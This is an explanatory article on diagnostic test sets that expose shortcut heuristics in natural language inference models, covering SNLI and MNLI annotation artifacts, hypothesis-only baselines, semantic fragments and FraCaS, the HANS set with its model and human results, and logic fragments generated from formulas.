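# Diagnostic test sets that expose shortcut heuristics in language models

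## Why a high test score can hide a shortcut

A diagnostic set is a test set that researchers build to check one stated hypothesis about how a model behaves. For language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce words, the hypothesis is usually about a shortcut, or heuristic. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but is not a valid way to do the task. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a shortcut because it also gives the right answer on most of their items. Researchers developed much of the method on one task, natural language inference, and most of the examples below come from that task.

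### The task and its two large datasets

Natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which could be true or false given the premise.

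These sentences come from the crowdworker instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 workers saw captions of photographs, without the photographs, and wrote one new sentence for each label. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, of which 10,000 are for development and 10,000 for testing. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI (or MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data, so the test data have a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the others. *Lost in Inference*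 (2024) still used both corpora to evaluate large language models.

Developers can teach a model such a task by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on labelled examples, changing its internal weights. They can also use few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and places a few solved examples before the question.

### Three points out of a hundred

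SNLI's training, development and test sets share no captions, so the test premises are new to the model. But people wrote the hypotheses for all three sets in one collection effort, under the same instructions. The standard SNLI test is therefore an in-distribution test, meaning that its examples were collected in the same way as the training data. Any regularity that the writers' habits left in the training pairs also appears in the test pairs, so a model that has learned it scores higher on the test.

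An invented example shows how much credit a heuristic can earn. Suppose a test has 100 items, and the task is to decide whether each hypothesis contradicts its premise. The intended rule is to compare the two sentences. The heuristic is to answer "contradiction" exactly when the hypothesis contains a negation word such as *not* or *nobody*. Suppose the heuristic gives the correct answer on 97 items, called supporting items, and the wrong answer on the other three, called conflicting items. In two of the conflicting items, a negated hypothesis follows from the premise ("The shop is closed", "The shop is not open"). The third is the pair about the dogs and the couch, which is a contradiction with no negation word. A model that applies the heuristic scores 97 without using the premise.

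Let *q* be the share of conflicting items that a model gets right, and assume that it gets every supporting item right. Its score is then 97 + 3*q*. A model that relies entirely on the heuristic (*q* = 0) scores only three points below one that has fully mastered the task (*q* = 1), and ordinary mistakes can easily erase that difference. A model that compares the sentences but gets five items wrong scores 95, which ranks it below the model that ignores the premise. With 100 items, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points at this level. A larger test reduces that error but not the ambiguity, since nobody can tell from a score of 97% on 10,000 items which 300 the model missed, or why.

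Training does little to favour the intended rule over the heuristic. If the training data have the same mix, the heuristic fails on three examples in a hundred, and these exceptions are hard to tell from labelling errors because human labels are noisier than that. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about 57,000 SNLI pairs, the writer's own label differed from the majority label in 6.8% of cases, and another 2.0% had no majority.

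### What the hypothesis alone gives away

In 2018 three groups independently showed that SNLI contains regularities of this kind. They withheld the premise. Without it the question generally has no answer, since whether some puppies are chasing a stick depends on the premise. Accuracy should then stay near one third, which is roughly the rate for always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple text classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network that encodes the sentence word by word. The table gives their accuracies in percent, beside those of DIIN, one of the strongest models of the time, which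 read both sentences. (The neural network's MNLI figures are for the development data, the rest for the test data.)

| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only, fastText | Hypothesis only, neural network | Both sentences, DIIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 86.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 77.0 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 |

In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) reached the same conclusion about SNLI with an even cruder model, Naive Bayes.

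Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts: patterns that annotators leave in a dataset and that give away the label. To find them they computed, for each word and label, the pointwise mutual information

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts and grows as they occur together more often. Entailed hypotheses favoured generic words such as *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors*, and vague quantities such as *at least*. Neutral ones favoured modifiers and superlatives (*tall*, *sad*, *popular*, *favorite*) and clauses of cause or purpose with words such as *because*. Contradictions favoured *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*, along with *sleeping*, which rules out nearly any activity in a caption, and *cat*, probably because so many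 of the photographs show dogs.

Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In their SNLI counts, all 52 occurrences of *Nobody* were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of *sleeping*. They attribute the *sleeping* pattern to workers choosing the easiest way to write a false caption, which was to say that the person was asleep. The instructions may have encouraged other habits. Their sample answers about the two dogs use *animals* and *outdoors*, leave out the number of dogs, and add the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found all of these patterns across the corpus.

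No single word accounts for a score of 67%, though. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, and the classifier adds up many weak cues, including length. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. A model that also sees the premise can use word overlap between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the rest. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a pair is an entailment roughly 96 times in 100, which is close to the invented example above. HANS, a diagnostic set from 2019, tests whether models rely on this regularity.

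A good hypothesis-only score can come from knowledge about the world, which is not obviously cheating, rather than from an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on six. In one of the six, each hypothesis gives a property of something in a sentence, and the model correctly classified "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as probably false. An artifact also doesn't make any particular item wrong. A hypothesis containing *nobody* can correctly contradict a caption, and the fault lies in how the items are distributed.

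High hypothesis-only scores show that a dataset permits a shortcut, but not that a particular model takes it. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into items that fastText had classified correctly ("Easy") and items that it had not ("Hard"). DIIN scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap is consistent with their conclusion that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the Hard items may be harder for other reasons too. DIIN's score on them is still far above the one third expected by chance, so it had evidently learned something from the premise. Removing the Easy items would not have rid the data of artifacts either. Removing every contradiction that contains *no*, for example, would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels.

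A cleaner test changes the items so that the cue stops working. Benjamin Heinzerling describes one in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019). Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to choose which of two background assumptions makes an argument valid. It scored 77%, where guessing gives 50%. When they showed BERT only the two assumptions, it still scored 71%. They then built a version of the dataset in which words such as *not* no longer favoured either answer, and accuracy fell to chance.

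For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to defeat the models of the time. Versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that saw only the hypotheses did poorly, but in the second and third rounds the full RoBERTa was not much better. The problem also remained when a language model wrote the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain cues much like those in the crowdworkers' hypotheses, but in a more regular form.

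### Where the idea of a fragment comes from

If writers' habits are the trouble, one remedy is to specify sentences instead of collecting them. Semanticists were doing this long before neural networks. In *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973), the logician Richard Montague described a small piece of English, which he kept "as simple and restricted as it can be" while covering the puzzling cases of quantification and reference that he knew. Logicians and linguists already used the word "fragment", but Montague insisted that a fragment be complete, with explicit rules for which sentences belong to it and what each of them means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* lists this among the salient points of his approach.

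The step from theory to testing came with FraCaS, a European project on computational semantics. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) set out a suite of inference problems in *Using the Framework*. The machine-readable version, Stanford NLP Group's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, contains 346 problems, each with one or more premises and a question to be answered yes, no or unknown. One problem has the premises that every Italian man wants to be a great tenor and that some Italian men are great tenors, and asks, "Are there Italian men who want to be a great tenor?" The answer is yes, but the second premise is needed because "every" in standard logic does not guarantee that there are any Italian men. Haruta et al. (2022) describe FraCaS as one of the origins of NLI benchmarks, though its makers meant it for systems that parse a sentence and then reason over a logical formula.

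Experts wrote the FraCaS problems by hand, which is why there are only 346. A definition that Ian Pratt-Hartmann gave in 2004 removes that limit. A fragment, for him, is a subset of a language together with a semantics that translates its sentences into a formal system such as first-order logic. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, give a small example with four sentence forms, where *p* and *q* stand for nouns such as *artist* or *beekeeper*:

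- Every *p* is a *q*: ∀x(p(x) → q(x))
- No *p* is a *q*: ∀x(p(x) → ¬q(x))
- Some *p* is a *q*: ∃x(p(x) ∧ q(x))
- Some *p* is not a *q*: ∃x(p(x) ∧ ¬q(x))

Once the translation is fixed, an item's label can be calculated. A set of premises entails a hypothesis exactly when the premises and the hypothesis's negation cannot all be true. Suppose every artist is a beekeeper and no beekeeper is a carpenter. These premises entail "No artist is a carpenter," because its negation, "Some artist is a carpenter," would require someone who both is and is not a carpenter. If the premises are consistent with one another but not with the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. If neither test succeeds, the label is neutral. A program can fill the sentence forms with nouns and label thousands of items without annotators. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson,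 Hu and colleagues (2019) adopted Pratt-Hartmann's definition of a fragment to generate tests for neural models. Research on shortcuts uses "fragment" a little more loosely, for any restricted part of a task or language that is specified by rules and can be used to generate test items with known answers.

The restriction has a drawback that linguists pointed out in Montague's time. The parts of a language interact, so someone who studies one of them in isolation may think they understand more than they do.

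### Benchmarks and diagnostic sets

SNLI and MNLI are benchmarks, which sample a task broadly and yield an overall score for comparing models. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, acknowledged that benchmarks are convenient because anyone can reuse the same annotated data indefinitely. He also relayed a concern that years of reuse lead a whole research community to overfit to the peculiarities of one test set. One alternative he proposed was for linguists to alter real sentences to bring out a chosen phenomenon, instead of annotating whatever text came along.

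The builder of a diagnostic set starts from a suspected heuristic and picks items according to what it predicts, without trying to match how often such sentences occur in real text. In the negation example, a set of 50 supporting and 50 conflicting items would change the score from 97 + 3*q* to 50 + 50*q*. The model that ignores the premise drops from 97 to 50, while the careful model, which makes occasional mistakes, stays near 95. Scoring the two halves separately is better still, because an overall 50 could also come from guessing, whereas a guessing model is very unlikely to score 100% on the supporting half and 0% on the conflicting half.

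The two kinds of test therefore support different conclusions. A score of 50% on the diagnostic set is not the model's accuracy on English, because the builder chose the proportion of conflicting items. The set also tests only for the heuristic its builder had in mind. For example, a model that relies on hypothesis length could pass every negation item if length happened to correlate with the correct answer.

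## From a suspected heuristic to test items: the HANS set

In SNLI, sentence pairs with complete word overlap are nearly always labeled entailment, so overlap is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models trained on MNLI had learned this shortcut. Its diagnostic set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of 30,000 short sentence pairs that a program generated from hand-written patterns.

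### Three nested heuristics

"Word overlap" is too vague to test, so McCoy and colleagues split it into three exact rules. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, in whatever order. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. (Mathematicians let a subsequence skip elements, but here it may not.)

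The constituent heuristic, which is narrower still, is to assume that a premise entails every constituent that could stand as a sentence. A constituent consists of all the words under one branching point of a parse tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into phrases, and those into smaller phrases, down to single words.

| Heuristic | Item | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Supporting | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. |
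| Lexical overlap | Conflicting | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Supporting | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | Conflicting | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Supporting | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. |
| Constituent | Conflicting | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

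The sentence about the senator shows how a run of words can fail to be a constituent. Its structure is

[The senator [near [the lawyer]]] [danced].

The words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent, but "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase that gives the senator's location, so no branch of the parse tree contains exactly those three words. "The actor slept", by contrast, is a complete clause inside the sentence that begins with "If".

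The three heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. Lexical overlap therefore covers the most sentence pairs and the constituent heuristic the fewest. All three lead to the same wrong answer on the "If" item. Only the lexical overlap heuristic applies to the item about the doctors, because the hypothesis reorders the premise's words.

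Because the heuristics are nested, a tester can tell them apart. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic should fail every conflicting item in HANS, while one that follows just the constituent heuristic, and otherwise does the task properly, should fail only the constituent items.

### Why a model might learn them

McCoy and colleagues had two reasons to expect these heuristics, and the main one was the training data. They searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for cases where each heuristic applies and counted how often it gives the correct label. The heuristics are nested, so the 2,158 pairs in the top row include the 1,274 in the row below.

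| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Heuristic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 contradicting pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training data. A model could get all of them wrong and lose almost no training accuracy, so training does little to discourage the heuristic. But the supporting pairs are also rare, since complete overlap occurs in only 0.6% of the data. A model that follows the strict rule has probably learned that entailed hypotheses tend to share words with their premises, with complete overlap as the extreme case, rather than learning the rule from those pairs alone.

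In 133 of the 261 pairs that count against the overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle all of these and keep the heuristic if it also learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation word and the hypothesis does not. That leaves 128 pairs against the heuristic and 2,158 in its favour.

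In a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) found evidence that models learn the second shortcut. They tested five neural networks on pairs such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". The hypothesis doesn't follow, with or without the "no", because a person can hear a fact about some tapes without hearing the tapes. The networks scored 61% to 75% on MNLI but only 3% to 24% on the pilot items, and most of the items they got right had a negation word in the premise. When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, so even the few correct answers had mostly come from a shortcut.

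The other 128 pairs are harder to explain away. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." In another, the premise says that executives "were free to exercise their stock options", and the hypothesis drops the last three words, which changes the meaning of "exercise". But these pairs have little in common, and McCoy and colleagues judged them too rare to make a model less likely to learn the heuristics.

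These examples are probably rare because of how people write false sentences. McCoy and Linzen conjectured that an untrained annotator who needs a contradiction of "The book on the table is blue" is very unlikely to write "The table is blue." Writers change the content or add a "not" instead of cutting a misleading piece out of the premise. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the same shortage affects any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write this way, because MNLI spans several genres and the shortage is therefore unlikely to be specific to one of them.

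Their other reason concerned how models take in a sentence. They chose three architectures that represent sentences differently, each of which seemed prone to one of the heuristics:

- DA (Decomposable Attention, 2016) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and ignores their order, so the lexical overlap heuristic suits it.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, 2017) reads each sentence word by word in both directions, which might favour the subsequence heuristic.
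- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network, 2016) receives a parse tree with each sentence and combines words into phrases accordingly, which might favour the constituent heuristic.

The HANS evaluation included BERT because it was among the best models on MNLI at the time. Unlike the other models tested, BERT had learned from a large amount of general text before its training on MNLI.

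### From a sentence pattern to 30,000 items

For the pilot, McCoy and Linzen assembled premises from pieces of MNLI sentences, so that every word and word combination would have appeared in the models' training data. They generated 200 pairs and paid three crowdworkers to check each one. Only 88 were usable; the rest made no sense or did not clearly have the intended label. HANS avoids most of these unusable pairs by using templates, sentence patterns with slots for words from a fixed list.

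A template for the subsequence heuristic shows how this works. The builder needs a premise that contains an unbroken run of words which looks like a sentence but which the premise does not entail. English makes this easy, because a phrase such as "by the actor" follows the noun it describes. If the noun is the subject of the sentence, the last noun of the phrase ends up directly before the verb, although the verb has a different subject. Writing N for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, the pattern is

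The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

Filling the slots can give the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran." The premise means that the lawyer ran and leaves open whether the actor did, so the correct label is non-entailment. The label depends only on the pattern, so it is the same for every choice of words. With 32 noun forms (16 nouns, singular and plural), five prepositions and eight verbs that take no object, this pattern has almost 40,000 versions, before counting verbs that do take an object.

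A supporting template for the same heuristic looks almost identical:

The N₁ and the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

"The actor and the professor shouted" entails "The professor shouted", but "The actor near the professor shouted" does not. To answer both correctly, a model has to take account of the word between the nouns. A model that only checks whether the second sentence appears as an unbroken run of words in the first will answer "entailment" both times.

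McCoy and colleagues wrote five supporting and five conflicting templates for each heuristic. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 10,000 items per heuristic and 30,000 overall. Many templates come in several versions. For instance, a relative clause may describe the subject in one version and the object in another. Each group of 1,000 is therefore better described as a subcase, a set of items that share one construction and one correct label.

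The 1,000 items in each subcase differ mostly in vocabulary, so a model that fails one will often fail the others for the same reason. Having so many items makes the statistical error on a subcase tiny, but how far the results extend to other constructions depends on the 30 subcases, not the 30,000 items.

### Controls and scoring

A wrong answer on a conflicting item should count against the model only if the model could reasonably have got it right, and the model should not be able to reach a correct answer by some easier method. Several features of HANS help meet these requirements.

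Reversing "The student read the book" gives "The book read the student," which a model could reject as implausible without comparing it with the premise. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from earlier work in which every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb and as the object of every transitive verb, so that doctors can visit lawyers and lawyers can visit doctors. When a template needed other words, they checked the additions by hand. In the lexical overlap items, the hypotheses also have the same form whichever label is correct ("The tourists supported the authors"), so the hypothesis alone gives a model almost no information about the label.

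A second control covers verbs that can appear in more than one construction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer," but a model can only get this right if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". A reader who had seen the verb only in sentences such as "I believed the man" might well make the mistake. HANS therefore uses only those verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. HANS also supplies parse trees for SPINN, which needs them as input. These trees are modelled on the output of the parser used for MNLI, which generally parsed HANS sentences correctly when checked.

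HANS also separates the items for each heuristic. In lexical overlap items, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in subsequence items, it is never a constituent of the premise. Without this rule, a model that followed only the constituent heuristic could fail some lexical overlap items, and researchers might wrongly infer from its score that it ignored word order.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But someone who says "The actor was helped by the judge" normally implies that the help went one way, so under MNLI's loose instructions an annotator could label "The actor helped the judge" a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took the label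 a model scored highest of the three and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

An alternative was to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities. Suppose a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. Its highest-scoring label is entailment, but non-entailment has 60% in total. In practice the choice hardly mattered, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging the labels before training also produced similar results. If anything, merging helps a model on conflicting items, because a model that picked among the three labels at random would get two thirds of them right.

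### How the four models scored

The table gives accuracies in percent. These are results from 2019, and researchers have since run far larger models on the same items.

| Model | MNLI test | Supporting: lexical overlap | Supporting: subsequence | Supporting: constituent | Conflicting: lexical overlap | Conflicting: subsequence | Conflicting: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
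| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" on almost every HANS item, whether or not it was correct. Their overall scores, between 50% and 55%, were close to chance, but they scored far below chance on the items where that answer was wrong.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is consistent with the heuristics. The design of HANS does not support a stronger claim. Every item has complete word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" for some other reason, such as the sentences being short and plain, would get much the same scores. HANS has no items without overlap that would expose the difference. The MNLI counts are separate evidence that makes overlap the more likely explanation.

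The results did not support the idea that each architecture would adopt its own heuristic. SPINN failed 98% of the lexical overlap items and 94% of the subsequence items, which it should have passed if it had learned only the constituent heuristic. It did best on the constituent items, where the hypothesis suggested it would be weakest. McCoy and colleagues point out that any model can adopt the broadest heuristic, lexical overlap, because all models have access to the individual words.

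DA was bound to get some of the items wrong because it ignores word order. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors" but not "The authors supported the tourists," and DA receives those two hypotheses as the same input. It must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. It scored 100% on supporting passives and 0% on conflicting ones. ESIM had the same two scores although it reads words in order, which means it had the information to tell the hypotheses apart but did not use it.

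SPINN did slightly better than DA and ESIM after learning from the same data, so McCoy and colleagues argue that MNLI does contain some evidence against the heuristics, which a model that works with parse trees is better placed to exploit. The lead is weak support for this. SPINN scored eight to ten points higher than DA and ESIM on conflicting constituent items but four to six points lower on supporting ones, so part of the gain may reflect a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" whatever the item. Random differences between training runs also make small gaps hard to interpret. BERT's larger lead could come from the general text it had already learned from and not from its architecture, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. When they retrained the models with HANS-like items added to MNLI, all but DA did well on every heuristic, so most of the failures were not due to limits on what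 the architectures could represent.

### Uneven results within a heuristic

BERT's averages hide large differences between subcases. The next table gives SPINN's and BERT's accuracy, in percent, on the 15 conflicting subcases. DA and ESIM scored below 5% on all of them, except that DA reached 14% on clauses under "if" and similar words.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
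| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 3 | 0 |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 1 | 25 |
| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 6 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 1 | 39 |
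| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 0 |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 9 | 2 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0 | 6 |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 5 | 1 |
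| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 3 | 0 |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 11 | 10 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 29 | 50 |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 2 | 0 |
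| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 1 | 22 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 20 | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 0 | 8 |

BERT got none of the subject-object swaps right, though they are the simplest sentences in the set. It scored 39% on the conjunction items where the inference is invalid. On the supporting conjunction items, such as inferring "The secretaries saw the actors" from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors," it scored 77%, its lowest result on any supporting subcase. BERT therefore answered "entailment" for 77% of the valid inferences and 61% of the invalid ones. It distinguished them to some extent, but part of the 39% reflects a general tendency to answer "entailment" less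 often for sentences of this kind.

The result for clauses under "if" and similar words is better evidence that BERT drew a real distinction. BERT rejected about half of the inferences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" to "The doctor resigned," while it accepted nearly all of those such as "Because the banker ran" to "The banker ran," so it had evidently learned something about how these words differ. However, the subcase mixes "if", "unless", "in case" and "whether or not", so BERT could have handled some of them well and others badly.

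BERT had also not learned how conditionals work. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" leaves open whether the lawyer danced, and BERT got 0% of items of this type right. A model that took "if" to cast doubt only on the clause directly after it would produce exactly this combination of scores.

BERT also did worse on subsequence items (4%) than on constituent items (16%), even though every constituent is a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the constructions they picked for the subsequence heuristic may be harder, or that a model may follow a broad heuristic but make exceptions in special cases. The scores by subcase fit the second explanation fairly well, since three fifths of BERT's correct answers on conflicting constituent items came from clauses under "if" and similar words.

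### How people did on the same items

Some HANS sentences are hard to read. Most readers at first misread "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" because it has no comma after "presented". Psychologists had already shown that such sentences can leave people with a false belief. In a 2001 experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. If people fail HANS in the same way as models, failing it is not much of a criticism of a model.

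McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into 114 categories, each combining one version of a template with one key word (such as "believed" or "thought"). They drew 20 items from each category and collected five judgments per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 57 items plus ten easy controls. Five controls paired a sentence with itself, and five paired a sentence with its negation ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The doctor did not see the lawyer"). They discarded the answers of anyone who missed a control, which removed 105 workers and left 95. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project, two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher, each judged one item from every category as well as the controls.

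The linguists averaged 97%, so careful readers largely agree with the answer key. The 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on entailment items (75%) and non-entailment items (77%). BERT averaged about 97% on entailment items and 12% on non-entailment items.

That balance matters more than the 76% itself, because a reader who relied on the heuristics would do very well on supporting items and very badly on conflicting ones, as the models did. The crowdworkers showed no such gap, so the heuristics cannot account for most of their mistakes. They may still not have read closely, since working out 52% of the answers correctly and tossing a coin for the rest would also give 76% on both labels. An even average could also hide subcases, such as the sentences with the missing comma, in which people do make the same mistake as the models.

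Fewer than half of the 200 workers remained after screening, and the 76% is their score. They spent 8.9 seconds on each item, against 4.2 for those removed, so the figure describes the more attentive workers, and the full 200 would presumably have scored lower. The models had no comparable screening. The controls did not specifically remove people who used the heuristics, however. Someone who judged by word overlap would correctly accept a sentence paired with itself, and the heuristic does not apply to the negated sentences, which contain words missing from their premises. The screening is therefore unlikely to have created the balance directly, although hurried readers may rely on overlap more than patient ones do, and the average excludes their answers.

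McCoy and colleagues also compare the 76% with a human score of 92% on MNLI and conclude that HANS is harder for people. But the 92%, from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), was measured differently. Nangia and Bowman hired workers through another platform, gave them 20 practice items with answers, and excluded those who got fewer than 65% of them right. The most important difference is that their 92% is the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers, whereas the 76% is an average over individuals. If five people each had a 76% chance of choosing the correct one of two labels, and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 91% of the time. People tend to get the same items wrong, so the real gain would be smaller, but voting must still account for some of the 16-point gap.

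The practice was common in benchmark work. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises the human scores for SuperGLUE, a later and harder collection of language tasks. Those scores also rested on majority votes and, for some tasks, on workers who had scored at or above the median in training. The comparison with MNLI is secondary for HANS, because the models' failure shows in the gap of roughly 80 points or more between their scores on supporting and conflicting items. Neither the retained crowdworkers nor the choice of human baseline explains that gap.

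## Generating a fragment from a grammar or a logic

McCoy and colleagues started from a suspicion about how models go wrong. A researcher can also start from the task and generate items from a formally specified fragment, without suspecting any particular shortcut. Richardson and colleagues built eight fragments this way in 2019. Six cover elementary logic, and two cover monotonicity, which concerns whether replacing a word in a true sentence with a more general or more specific one must leave the sentence true.

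### Six fragments of elementary logic

The logic fragments use a fixed stock of names and a few relations, mainly visiting and being taller than someone.

| Fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Dave has only visited Israel. | Dave didn't visit Russia. | Entailment |
| Boolean | Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia. | Dan didn't visit Rwanda. | Entailment |
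| Quantifier | Everyone has visited every place. | Virgil didn't visit Barry. | Neutral |
| Counting | Nellie has visited Carrie, Billie, John (and so on, for more than ten names). | Nellie has visited more than 10 people. | Entailment |
| Conditionals | Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia. | Bill didn't visit Russia. | Contradiction |
| Comparatives | John is taller than Gordon and Erik. | Erik is taller than Gordon. | Neutral |

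Salvatore, Finger and Hirata had already written two-label templates for five of the six fragments. Richardson and colleagues extended these to three labels and wrote the sixth fragment, which covers conditionals. Each fragment has 5,000 pairs, with 3,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The names in the test pairs never appear in the training pairs, so a model cannot pass by memorising names.

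The conditional fragment shows how a formula becomes a sentence pair. Let *p* stand for "Dave visited Israel" and *q* for "Bill visited Russia". One template is

[(p → q) ∧ p], q ⇒ entailment,

with the premise in brackets and the hypothesis after the comma. The formula p → q ("if *p* then *q*") is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Since the premise also asserts *p*, the only way for all of it to be true is for *q* to be true as well. The premise and ¬q (not *q*) therefore cannot both be true, so the label is entailment. A program then writes out the formulas in English. The premise becomes "Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia," and the hypothesis becomes "Bill visited Russia."

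Two more templates produce the other labels. If the hypothesis is ¬q, the same premise contradicts it. If the premise is (p → q) ∧ ¬p, Dave did *not* visit Israel and Bill's action is left open, so both q and ¬q are neutral.

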